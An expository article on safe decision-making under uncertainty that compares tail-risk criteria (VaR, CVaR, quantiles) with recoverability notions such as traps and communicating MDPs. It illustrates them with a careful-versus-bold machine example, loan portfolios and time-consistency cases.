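# Tail-Risk Criteria and Recoverability in Safe Decision-Making under Uncertainty

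## Two questions about safety, and the models used to ask them

Safe decision-making under uncertainty is the study of how to choose actions when their results are uncertain and some could be bad. Researchers in operations research, finance, control theory and machine learning commonly judge whether a course of action is safe by asking either how bad the bad outcomes are or whether one can recover from them.

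How severe a loss is and whether it can be recovered from are separate questions, though in ordinary talk people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. A trading firm can lose a fortune in a bad month and earn it back by the summer. A small scratch on a space telescope's mirror is permanent, even though it spoils each picture only slightly.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, phrase the first question as "How bad are the bad cases?" and object that the expected value does not answer it. The usual answers are value at risk and conditional value at risk, which both measure the bad tail. The second question is central to Ryabko and Hutter (2008), who look for environments where a learner can recover from early mistakes in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with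 Arbitrary Dependence*. Both questions also arise in law, where Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes a precautionary principle for each. When a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later; when an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special care against the worst case.

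García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the methods a little differently, into those that change what the learner optimises and those that change how it explores. Tail measures belong to the first group. The second group is only loosely connected to recoverability, since a learner can avoid a dangerous state without anyone asking whether it could recover from it.

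### Policies, rewards and returns

Both questions require a model of someone acting over time, and the standard one is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, each with a set of available actions. For each state and action, it gives the probabilities of the next state and of the reward, a number that measures how good the step was. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's best-known textbook, illustrates the idea with a robot that collects empty cans. Depending on its battery level, the robot searches for cans, waits for someone to bring one, or goes home to recharge. Searching is the better way to find cans, but it is also riskier because it drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot.

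A policy is a rule that picks an action based on what has happened so far. A policy that depends only on the current state (and the time left, if there is a deadline) is enough to maximise expected reward in a known MDP. It may not be enough for tail criteria, which is one reason to let the policy use the whole history.

One run of a policy produces a sequence of rewards, and the return is their total, discounted total or average. Because the environment is random, the return is a random variable, so the same policy started twice from the same state can give different returns. The *value* of the policy is its mean return. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice of treating the return as a random variable to work by Sobel in 1982. This practice is useful because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, two actions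 may have the same expected return but very different risk profiles.

### A machine that can run carefully or boldly

An operator must decide how to run a machine that is in the state "start". Running it carefully yields 5 a day. Starting it boldly yields 10 a day with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the machine breaks at once and yields 0.

The machine comes in two versions. In the permanent version, the operator can never leave the state reached on the first morning, whether the machine is running carefully, running boldly or broken. In the repairable version, the operator can return to the start from any state, but the day spent returning yields no reward. A failed start therefore means zero reward on two days, the day of the breakage and the day of the repair.

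| State | Action | Pay that day | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start carefully | 5 | Running carefully |
| Start | Start boldly | 10 with probability 0.9; 0 with probability 0.1 | Running boldly; broken |
| Running carefully | Carry on | 5 | Running carefully |
| Running boldly | Carry on | 10 | Running boldly |
| Broken | Wait | 0 | Broken |
| Any state but the start | Go back (repairable version only) | 0 | Start |

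On the permanent machine, the careful policy pays a certain 5 a day. Under the bold policy, nine runs in ten pay 10 a day and the tenth pays nothing, so the expected pay is 9 a day. If the careful policy paid a certain 9 instead, the two would have the same expected value, but an operator might still care a great deal which one to use.

On the repairable machine, the natural bold policy is to try again after each failure. The expected number of failures before the first success is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so the operator expects to lose two ninths of a day, worth about 2.2 units of reward. But one run in a thousand begins with three failures in a row and loses at least six days.

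Higher rewards are better in this example, so the bad tail is at the low end. Much of the finance literature measures losses instead, which puts the bad tail at the high end. The fraction of runs in the bad tail is p. With p = 0.1, the worst tenth of bold runs on the permanent machine are exactly the runs in which the machine broke.

### Discounting and the long-run average

A discounted return is the sum of all rewards, with the reward t days from now multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a machine that yields a reward of 10 a day forever has a return of 100. If its first bold start fails and the second succeeds, the return is 81, so the failure reduces it by 19 percent. With γ = 0.99, the same failure reduces the return by about 2 percent.

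The long-run average reward is the extreme case, in which any finite number of bad days has no effect. It is the limit, as T grows, of the total reward of the first T days divided by T. The operator who keeps trying on the repairable machine therefore gets a long-run average of 10 with probability 1, however many starts failed first. This average is taken over the days of one run, while the expected value averages over runs. Křetínský and Meggendorfer accordingly treat the long-run average as a random variable with its own bad tail. On the permanent machine, for example, it is either 10 or 0 after a bold start.

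The two measures can favour different actions when the repairable machine is running carefully. Carrying on is worth 5/(1 − γ). Going back means a day without pay, after which the operator starts boldly and retries after each failure. This plan is worth 9γ / ((1 − γ)(1 − 0.1γ²)), which is more than carrying on when γ exceeds about 0.54. For a less patient operator, the best choice under the discounted measure is to stay at 5 a day for ever, even though a short interruption would lead to 10 a day.

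Every finite MDP has a threshold for the discount factor γ, named after the mathematician David Blackwell. Above it, any policy that is best for one discount factor remains best for all larger ones and also has the best long-run average. This threshold can be extremely close to 1, so a discount factor of 0.99 may be too low to guarantee the best long-run average. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites constructions with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold is of the order of 2 to the power n/3, or about a million for 60 states. The running time of the usual algorithms also grows with 1/(1 − γ).

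### Regret, traps and ways back

So far the operator has known the odds. A learner has to discover them, and the standard measure of how well it does so is regret, the expected reward it loses compared with a policy that knew the environment from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of days, the average loss per day approaches zero and the learner has in effect learned. Regret that grows in proportion to time means the learner keeps losing reward at a steady average rate.

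Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret of this second, linear kind, and gives a two-state example. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 each time. Action *b* leads to a second state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the learner does. A second environment swaps the two actions. Suppose a learner that cannot tell which environment it is in begins with *b* with probability q. Over T days it loses about qT in the first environment and (1 − q)T in the second. These losses add up to T, so in one of the environments it loses at least half of the available reward, whatever it does later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the same problem "Heaven or Hell" because the learner can neither ignore an untried action nor risk taking it. They observe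 that nearly all of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the learner can make up for any error later, which is not true of errors such as crashing a self-driving car.

A less obvious escape is to define regret so that the learner is compared only with what was still possible from the states it actually reached, as some results do. Once the permanent machine has broken, every action earns a reward of 0, so under this definition the operator makes no further mistakes. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner that has entered Hell then counts as a success. A regret bound of this kind therefore doesn't guarantee that the machine still runs.

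More generally, a trap is a situation from which the best long-run value is out of reach. The broken state of the permanent machine is clearly a trap, but so is careful running, because it fixes the pay at 5 a day, 4 less than the expected pay from a bold start, and the operator can never change course. Under Kosoy's formal definition, an action is trap-free when it preserves the best expected long-run value, so at the start of the permanent machine the bold action is trap-free and the careful one is not. This will seem odd to readers who expect the idea of a trap to favor caution, but it follows from measuring losses by expected value. It also illustrates, in a small way, Sunstein's warning about the principle for irreversible harm, that such harms sometimes lie on all sides of a problem.

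The simplest way to rule out traps in a finite MDP is to require that it be *communicating*, meaning that from every state some policy eventually reaches every other. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an equivalent test: a policy that tries every action with some positive probability in each state must keep returning to every state. The repairable machine passes this test and the permanent one fails. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) notes that the best long-run average in a communicating MDP is the same from every starting state. On the repairable machine it is 10, even from the broken state. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes non-communicating MDPs, which can have separate regions, each with its own best average. The permanent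 machine has three such regions, with best averages of 5, 10 and 0.

Regret theory measures how well connected an MDP is by its diameter, the longest expected travel time from any state to any other when each trip uses its fastest policy. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) states that the diameter is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating. For the repairable machine it is 20 days, the time to get from running to *broken*, a trip the operator has no reason to make. Going back to the start takes a day, and making a bold start fail takes another 19 days on average. Recovery, from broken to running boldly, takes only 2.2 days, so a large diameter doesn't prove that recovery is slow. Ryabko and Hutter accordingly require only that an agent can get back to high rewards from wherever it is, which is weaker than requiring that it can return to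 any given state.

Being able to return also doesn't limit the cost of returning. If every repair cost a million, the machine would still be communicating, with a best long-run average of 10.

### Known odds and unknown environments

The operator's 0.1 could be a known probability or only an estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) calls a decision "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known. Some authors reserve "under ignorance" for cases with no probabilities at all. The entry gives an example that fits the machine well. After long experience with a component, engineers can treat its failure frequencies as known, but for a new type of component they have only experts' estimates, which need continual updating. Strictly speaking, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty,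 and treating the probabilities as known is a simplification.

Suppose that the 0.1 comes from the factory. One machine in ten is a dud that breaks at every bold start, the other nine never break, and nobody can tell them apart by looking. On the first morning the prospects are the same as before, 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Whether breakage comes from chance or from a dud never matters to the owner of a single permanent machine, but it matters on the repairable machine after the first failure. If breakage is pure chance, the operator should try again, and will end up at 10 a day. If it marks a dud, trying again is useless, and the operator should run the machine carefully at 5.

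The repairable dud contains no trap, because the operator still gets 5 a day, the most a dud can produce, after a short delay. But the bad tail remains, since one operator in ten earns half as much as the others forever, despite making no avoidable mistake.

Luis and colleagues use two distributions to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The distribution of *returns* describes chance within a given environment, and the distribution of *values* describes ignorance about which environment one is in. If breakage on the permanent machine is chance, a bold start has a single value, 9 a day, and all the spread is in the returns. If some machines are duds, the value is either 10 or 0, and no spread remains once one knows which machine one has. Data can narrow the distribution of values to a point but can't reduce the spread that comes from chance.

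Both approaches to safety have to deal with both kinds of uncertainty. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, considers one-time decisions and treats an agent's attitude to risk as separate from its knowledge of the environment, so an agent can be averse to risk even when it knows the odds perfectly, or indifferent to risk when it hardly knows them. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an automated taxi that starts each morning without knowing the traffic and learns about it while driving, whereas the traffic lights remain a matter of chance all day. The direct route through the centre is quickest on average, but bad traffic and a run of red lights occasionally combine to make the journey extremely long. Rigter and colleagues prove that conditional value at risk, applied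 to the total return together with the prior beliefs about the traffic, guards against both sources of uncertainty at once, so tail criteria do not require known odds.

The recovery question matters in large part because a learner may not know its environment. Ryabko and Hutter remark that finding the best policy in a known environment is a matter of computation. A learner that does not know its environment will take some wrong actions while learning about it, so it needs an environment in which those actions do not ruin everything that follows. Chance matters too. An operator who knows all the odds for the repairable machine and always chooses correctly will still break it on one bold start in ten.

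## Judging a policy by its worst outcomes: quantiles, VaR and CVaR

The owner of a permanent machine makes a single decision, on the first morning. A bold start has an expected pay of 9 a day, but no owner ever receives that amount. Someone with a thousand such machines that break independently can start them all boldly and will almost certainly average between 8.7 and 9.3 per machine, so the expected value works as a forecast for that person. The owner of one machine has nothing to average over. If she needs 4 a day to pay the rent, a bold start gives her a 0.1 probability of losing her house, while a careful start carries no such risk.

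The case for tail criteria is strongest when a policy will be used only once or a few times. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, describe securing a certain level of satisfaction with high probability as a well-motivated aim in one-shot decisions. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, extend the point to policies used only a few times. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give the example of planning the shortest path to an organ for surgery, where some paths run too close to an artery or a nerve. The expected value weights each outcome only by its likelihood, so a small saving in most operations can outweigh a disaster in a few, even though each patient has only one operation.

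The standard deviation is not an adequate remedy because, as Křetínský and Meggendorfer point out, it measures spread without singling out the bad cases. Compare the bold start with a bet that pays 8 a day with probability 0.9 and 18 with probability 0.1. Both have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, but the worst result is 0 for the bold start and 8 for the bet. Judging by the worst possible run gives bad cases too much weight. It can include events of probability zero, such as a fair coin never landing heads, and Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, remarks that people who always maximised their lowest payoff would neither invest nor drive.

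### Value at risk

A quantile lies between these extremes. Křetínský and Meggendorfer define the value at risk of a return X at level p as

VaR_p(X) = sup { r : P(X ≤ r) ≤ p },

where "sup" means the upper limit of the thresholds r that qualify. At p = 0.05 this is roughly the best result among the worst 5 percent of runs. Banks usually label the level by the other side of the distribution, so a 95 percent VaR in a bank's report corresponds to p = 0.05 here.

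For a bold start, P(X ≤ r) is 0.1 when r is at least 0 but below 10, and 1 when r is 10 or more. The VaR is therefore 0 at p = 0.05 and 10 at p = 0.2. At exactly p = 0.1, the definition above gives 10, while a common alternative, the smallest r for which P(X ≤ r) is at least p, gives 0. A careful start has a VaR of 5 at every level, so an owner who maximises VaR will start carefully if p is below 0.1 and boldly if it is above.

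Křetínský and Meggendorfer repeat an older verdict that VaR is "seductive, but dangerous". A worse problem with it appears when breakdowns become more costly. Suppose a broken machine also leaks, and the leak costs its owner 1,000 a day for ever. The VaR of a bold start at p = 0.2 is still 10, because the share of runs that break is only 0.1, which is less than p. The expected pay, however, falls to −91. An owner who maximises VaR at this level would start boldly when even someone indifferent to risk would refuse, and would do the same if the leak cost a million. Lowering p to 0.05 fixes this case, but a disaster rarer than one in twenty would still not affect VaR.

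### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall in finance, is the average return over the whole bad tail, whereas VaR is the return at the tail's edge. If the return has a continuous distribution, CVaR is the mean of the returns at or below VaR. This formula fails for the machine, whose return takes only two values. At p = 0.2 the VaR is 10, and every run pays 10 or less, so the formula averages all the runs instead of the worst fifth and gives 9.

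Křetínský and Meggendorfer correct this by counting only as much of the probability at the threshold as it takes to fill the tail up to p. With v standing for VaR_p(X),

CVaR_p(X) = [ P(X < v) · E(X | X < v) + (p − P(X < v)) · v ] / p.

For a bold start at p = 0.2, v is 10. The tail contains breakdowns with probability 0.1, which return 0, and other runs with probability 0.1, which return 10, so the CVaR is (0.1 · 0 + 0.1 · 10)/0.2 = 5. At p = 0.05, the tail contains only breakdowns and the CVaR is 0. For p ≥ 0.1, the formula simplifies to 10 − 1/p, which rises to the mean of 9 at p = 1.

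| Level p | Bold start: VaR | Bold start: CVaR | Bold start with leak: VaR | Bold start with leak: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 or 10 | 0 | −1,000 or 10 | −1,000 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 3.3 | 10 | −663 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 10 | −495 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 10 | −192 |

The careful start scores 5 by either measure at every level p. Without the leak, the bold start is better by VaR for p between 0.1 and 0.2, but the careful start is better by CVaR. The two starts tie on CVaR at p = 0.2, and above that level the bold start is better by both measures. With the leak, the careful start is better by CVaR at every level, and also by expected value.

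Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that CVaR at level p is the average of the quantiles at all levels from 0 to p. For a bold start, the quantile is 0 at half the levels up to 0.2 and 10 at the other half, so CVaR at level 0.2 is again 5. Because CVaR is an average, it changes gradually with p, while VaR jumps from 0 to 10 at a single level. How the quantile is defined at that level does not affect CVaR, because the value at a single level does not change the average.

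Suppose the owner, finding the two starts tied at p = 0.2, chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. She then has a 5 percent chance of a breakdown and a 50 percent chance of careful running. A quarter of her worst fifth of runs are now breakdowns and the other three quarters pay 5, so the CVaR is 3.75, lower than that of either start. Expected value can't fall below that of both starts, because the mean of a coin toss between two policies is always the average of their means. Křetínský and Meggendorfer note that CVaR lacks this linearity. Some readers will find it irrational to dislike a toss between two equally good options, and the independence axiom of expected-utility theory does rule out such a preference.

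All these figures come from applying the measure once, to the whole return. That is enough for the permanent machine, because there is nothing to decide after the first morning. Godbout and Durand note that static CVaR can be time-inconsistent when there are later decisions.

### Coherence and the case of two loans

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any measure of risk should satisfy and called measures that have all four "coherent". Here ρ(X) denotes the risk of X in units of loss, so a larger ρ is worse. For the measures above, ρ is minus VaR or minus CVaR.

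- Monotonicity: if X never pays less than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain amount a to X lowers its risk by exactly a.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying X by a positive number h multiplies its risk by h.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Translation invariance makes ρ(X) an amount of money. Adding that much safe cash to X brings its risk to zero, so a supervisor can treat ρ(X) as the capital a bank should hold against X. Subadditivity requires that pooling two risks not create extra risk. VaR has the other three properties but is not subadditive.

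The failure can occur with just two loans, each of which loses 100 with probability 0.04. Each loan alone has a 5 percent VaR loss of 0, because its probability of default is below 5 percent. If the loans are independent, the probability that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 0.0784, so the pair has a 5 percent VaR loss of 100. By homogeneity, a lender who splits the money equally between the two borrowers has a VaR loss of 50, while one who lends it all to a single borrower has a VaR loss of 0. A lender who minimises VaR would therefore avoid diversifying.

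By contrast, the CVaR loss for the pair is less than the sum of the CVaR losses for the individual loans. A single loan's worst 5 percent is four-fifths default and one-fifth repayment, so its CVaR loss is 80. For the pair, both loans default with probability 0.0016, and single defaults fill the remaining 0.0484 of the tail. The pair's CVaR loss is therefore (0.0016 · 200 + 0.0484 · 100)/0.05, or about 103, compared with a sum of 160.

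*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (2001) makes the same point with two bonds, one from Nokia and one from Motorola, that never both default. The result is even stranger when each loan's default probability stays at 0.04 and only the dependence between defaults changes.

| The two loans | Chance of losing 100 | Chance of losing 200 | 5% VaR loss | 5% CVaR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
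| Always default together | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 160 |
| Are independent | 0.0768 | 0.0016 | 100 | 103 |
| Never default together | 0.08 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The pair of loans in which one default always causes the other is the safest by VaR but the most dangerous by CVaR.

*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* criticises textbooks for tending to demonstrate the subadditivity of VaR on normal distributions and letting readers assume that it holds for all others. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) prove in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* that if losses are normally distributed and the required expected return is a binding constraint, minimising VaR, CVaR or variance gives the same portfolio at the usual confidence levels. The choice of measure matters when the distribution is skewed, as with a loan that people usually repay or a machine that usually works.

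The correction for concentrated probability is essential to coherence. Without it, the "tail" of a single loan at the 5 percent level includes every outcome, so its mean loss is 4. The uncorrected mean for the independent pair is 102, far more than the two loans' separate total of 4 + 4. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the corrected version is coherent for every distribution whose expected loss is finite. In *Expected Shortfall*, published a year earlier, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) called talk of non-coherent risk measures "as useless and dangerous" as talk of a non-coherent measure of temperature.

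That claim is too strong for the choice of a policy. A bank adds up the results of many desks, so it needs limits on each desk that also limit the total. The owner of one machine has only one return. Křetínský and Meggendorfer note that finance varies the portfolio while the market stays the same, whereas in an MDP the payoff stays the same and one looks for the best random process. Subadditivity matters again when several machines pay into one account. For the single owner, the decisive objection to VaR is that it stays the same however large the leak is.

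### Targets and distorted probabilities

Averaging over a tail sounds like a two-stage job, in which one first locates the threshold and then averages below it. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to do both at once. In terms of rewards, their formula is

CVaR_p(X) = max over c of { c − E[(c − X)⁺] / p },

where (c − X)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of c, or zero if it does not. Think of c as a target. The owner receives the target as a credit and pays a fine of 1/p for every unit of shortfall. Raising the target by a small unit earns that unit and adds P(X < c)/p to the expected fine, so it is worth raising the target until the fraction of runs that miss it reaches p. This point is the VaR, and the net credit there is the CVaR.

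For a bold start at p = 0.2, a target c between 0 and 10 nets c − 0.1c/0.2, which is c/2. Above 10, every run misses the target and the net credit falls steeply. The best target is 10, which nets 5, as before. At p = 0.1, every target from 0 to 10 nets zero, and these targets tie for best. This tie corresponds to the disagreement between textbooks about the VaR at that level.

The formula made CVaR practical to optimise. One can search for the best decision and the best c together, which also gives the VaR of the solution. In a portfolio problem with a finite list of sampled scenarios, the search reduces to a linear program with one extra variable per scenario. VaR calculated from scenarios, by contrast, can have many local optima where a search can get stuck. The 1999 paper assumed continuous distributions. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev,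 2002) extended the approach to discrete distributions, which arise whenever a model consists of scenarios.

For any fixed c, the expression in braces is the expected value of a rescaled reward, in which each unit below c counts 1/p and units above c count for nothing. So in any single problem, a policy that maximises CVaR also maximises the expected value of some rescaled reward of this kind. But c depends on the returns available, so it changes from problem to problem. Maximising CVaR is therefore different from maximising expected utility with one fixed utility function.

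CVaR can also be understood in terms of mistaken probabilities. Godbout and Durand express it as the lowest expected return that an adversary could produce by reweighting the probabilities of the runs, provided that no probability grows by a factor of more than 1/p and the probabilities still sum to 1. At p = 0.2, the adversary can multiply a probability by up to five. It can therefore raise the breakdown probability from 0.1 to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the runs with a return of 10 and gives an expected return of 5. At p = 0.1 or below, the adversary can make breakdown certain.

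This shows why CVaR is coherent. The adversary can choose the worst reweighting for each of two returns when they are judged separately, but has to use a single reweighting for their sum, so the combined loss can't exceed the sum of the separate losses. This interpretation also makes CVaR useful to people who don't mind risk as such but distrust their estimates. An owner who suspects that the factory's figure of 0.1 could be up to five times too low, and who wants the best guaranteed mean, should maximise CVaR at p = 0.2. However, no level p protects against a kind of failure that the model leaves out, because the model gives it a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied.

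### The case for quantiles

The leak example counts against VaR only if the sizes of losses are meaningful, and often they aren't. Gilbert and Weng consider people who rate results as "excellent", "good" or "bad". To take a mean or a CVaR of such ratings, someone must first assign numbers to them, and the choice of numbers may determine the decision. A quantile requires only that the outcomes be ranked. At p = 0.05, the quantile is "broken" for a bold start and "running carefully" for a careful one, so the owner only has to know which of these she prefers.

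Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied people who maximise a quantile of their utility, and whose choices therefore stay the same under any rescaling that keeps the order of the outcomes. Rostek cites a later theorem by Christopher Chambers. Among rules that depend only on this order and never go against stochastic dominance, quantiles are essentially the only ones. (One option dominates another if, for every threshold, it has no greater chance of ending at or below it.)

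Rostek's own contribution is a set of five axioms about preferences between uncertain options:

- Ordering: the person has a consistent ranking of all the options.
- Pivotal monotonicity: every option has a pivotal event. Improving the outcome on that event improves the option, while changing the other outcomes makes no difference as long as those above the pivotal outcome don't fall below it and those below don't rise above it.
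- Comparative probability: if the person would strictly rather have the better of two prizes attached to event E than to event F, then changing what happens outside E and F never strictly reverses that preference.
- Non-degeneracy: the person strictly prefers some option to some other.
- Event continuity: one can divide the possible states into events so unlikely that altering the outcome on any one of them does not overturn a strict preference between two-outcome options.

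Rostek proves that, under a mild condition on the set of outcomes, preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the person maximises a quantile at some fixed level. The preferences determine the level uniquely, and they also determine the person's probabilities unless the level is 0 or 1. Level 0 means maximising the worst outcome, and level 1 means maximising the best.

The theorem depends mainly on pivotal monotonicity, and Rostek sums up the behaviour it describes as "pick a typical outcome and discard the tails". For a bold start at p = 0.2, the pivotal event is that the machine works. The axiom then allows the outcome of a breakdown to be anything worse than 10, including a leak that costs a million a day. So the theorem answers the complaint about the leak only for someone who accepts the axiom, and an owner who has to pay for the leak has good reason to reject it. If outcomes can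 only be ranked, the complaint can't be stated, because it is meaningless to call one outcome a thousand times worse than another.

Suppose an insurer offers to pay 10 a day if the machine (without the leak) breaks, in return for a daily premium. The expected payout is 1 a day. An owner who maximises VaR at p = 0.2 would pay nothing for this cover, because their VaR is already 10. An owner who maximises CVaR at the same level would pay up to 5 a day, because insurance replaces a CVaR of 5 with a certain income of 10 less the premium. Rostek finds a similar pattern in a stylised model of the American Medicare drug benefit with fairly priced cover. Even when full insurance is available, everyone except those who maximise the very worst outcome buys less than full cover, and some buy none. In the usual model of risk-averse expected utility, everyone insures fully.

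Quantiles also have the advantage when extreme values are very large or badly estimated. Suppose a loss exceeds x with probability 1/x for every x above 1. Its 1 percent VaR is 100, but its mean is infinite, and so is its CVaR loss at every level. If all the available policies have tails of this kind, CVaR can't rank them, but a quantile still can. Rostek illustrates quantiles' insensitivity to extreme values with a poll about how dense a road network should be. Citizens gain by exaggerating if the planner builds the average of their answers, but with the median, no one can do better than answer truthfully. Gilbert and colleagues report that Amazon optimises the 99.9 percent quantile for its cloud services, because it wants nearly all customers to be satisfied and a good average can hide many who aren't.

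Rostek replies that the subadditivity objection of Artzner and colleagues concerns VaR as practitioners generally use it, as a limit on what someone who maximises the mean may choose. People who maximise a quantile have no preference for diversification to begin with. Rostek accepts this consequence and advises against maximising a quantile wherever the spread of outcomes is a concern. Spread is a concern in most safety questions where outcomes have meaningful sizes, so quantiles are useful in a narrower set of cases, namely ranked outcomes, service guarantees, and tails too heavy to average.

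### Banking rules and the choice of level

Banking supervisors favor CVaR. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, moved its market-risk rules from a 1 percent VaR to a 2.5 percent expected shortfall, and Godbout and Durand describe CVaR as a gold standard in banking regulation. A coherent measure suits a bank almost ideally, because a bank pools many positions and somebody else has to bear any losses beyond its capital, so the size of those losses matters. The precedent is less relevant to someone making a single decision with no pooling, though the size of the losses still matters there.

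For a normal distribution, the old 1 percent VaR lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean and the new 2.5 percent CVaR lies 2.34 below it. The new rule therefore requires about the same capital as the old one for normally distributed risks, and more for those with heavy tails. Regulators calibrated the level to existing practice. Rockafellar and Uryasev likewise mention 10, 5 and 1 percent as commonly considered levels.

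No axiom determines which level p to use. CVaR is coherent at every level between 0 and 1, and Rostek's theorem allows any level. In Rostek's account, the level measures a person's aversion to downside risk, with lower levels for more cautious people, so it describes their attitude without justifying it. The decision about the permanent machine depends on this choice, because an owner who maximises CVaR starts carefully if p is below 0.2 and boldly if it is above. With VaR the switch comes at 0.1. VaR is more awkward to use, because raising p from 0.099 to 0.101 moves the score of a bold start from the worst possible to the best possible.

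Setting p very low for safety can greatly reduce expected income. Suppose an improved machine breaks on only one bold start in a thousand. The expected pay from a bold start is 9.99 a day, and its CVaR at p = 0.05 is 9.8. At p = 0.001 the CVaR is 0, and an owner who uses it to decide gives up almost half her expected income to avoid a one-in-a-thousand breakdown.

The reweighting view gives the most usable guidance for choosing p, because it treats 1/p as the largest factor by which one fears the probabilities are wrong, and records of past failures are evidence about that factor. An owner who needs a definite amount, such as 4 a day for the rent, may do better to fix that amount as the threshold and compare how likely each policy is to fall short of it, though she still has to decide what chance of losing the house is acceptable.

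Even after fixing the level, we must decide what counts as one outcome. A company with a thousand of the original machines could apply p = 0.05 to each machine separately. A bold start then scores 0 and a careful start scores 5, so the company runs every machine carefully and earns 5,000 a day. If the company instead applies p = 0.05 to its total earnings, the bold policy has a CVaR of about 8,800 a day. If a thousand separate owners each follow the criterion, they will all choose the careful start and together earn 5,000 a day. They would have earned about 9,000 with bold starts and an agreement to share the proceeds.

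## Tail criteria when decisions follow one another

The owner of a permanent machine decides only once, but most policies involve later decisions. An owner who faces later decisions can apply her criterion only at the start or reapply it whenever she learns something new. Both approaches lead to the same choices under expected value, but often not under CVaR.

### A plan that its maker abandons

Suppose half of all machines have a worn bearing, and an owner learns whether hers does only when she switches it on. A sound machine earns 10 in total. If the bearing is worn, she can run the machine carefully and earn a certain 3, or run it boldly with an even chance of earning 0 or 8. She judges plans by their CVaR at p = 0.5, the average return over the worst half of runs.

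Before she switches the machine on, the worst half of runs are those with a worn bearing, whichever plan she picks. They average 3 if she runs the machine carefully and 4 if she runs it boldly, so she plans to run it boldly. Then the bearing turns out to be worn. If she now applies the same criterion to the outcomes still possible, bold running scores 0 and careful running scores 3, so she drops her plan.

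| Action if the bearing is worn | Possible returns | CVaR before switching on | CVaR after finding the wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run carefully | 10 or 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Run boldly | 10, 8 or 0 | 4 | 0 |

Nothing unexpected has happened. She knew that the bearing might be worn and had already decided what to do about it.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a similar case at p = 0.1. An agent receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise faces a second choice, between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the plan to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7, and the plan to take the certain 0 has a CVaR of 0. If the agent reaches the second choice, the gamble's CVaR is −2, so the agent takes the 0.

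A criterion is time-consistent if it never causes this kind of reversal. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) defines the property roughly as follows. Suppose two streams of rewards are identical up to some later date. If the criterion will rate the first at least as high as the second on that date, whatever has happened by then, it must also rate the first at least as high today. The ratings of the owner's two plans break this rule. The plans are identical on a sound machine, and careful running rates higher on a worn one, yet the bold plan rates higher at the start. Expected value obeys the rule because the mean of the whole return is a weighted average of the means after each possible event, so raising one of those means can't lower the overall mean.

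Dynamic programming, the standard method for solving MDPs, also fails without time consistency. It starts from the last decision and works backwards, replacing each later situation with a single number, the value of acting well from there on. For the worn bearing with CVaR at 0.5, it would record a value of 3 for careful running and discard bold running, although the bold plan has the better CVaR.

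### Whether to keep the plan

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, treat time consistency as the most basic requirement of long-run planning, because without it people can't count on their future selves to carry out their current plans. A person in that position may have to pay to bind herself. At the start, the owner rates the bold plan at 4 and what she will actually do at 3, so she would pay up to 1 for a lock that disables the careful setting. If the bearing proves worn, the locked machine is worth 0 to her and the unlocked one 3, so she would pay up to 3 to have the lock removed. Someone who sells her both the lock and its removal at nearly full price leaves her with about 9 on a sound machine and −1 on a worn one, where she could have had 10 and 3 by buying nothing. An owner who foresees this will keep her money, but she settles for a plan she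 rates at 3 when one she rates at 4 was available.

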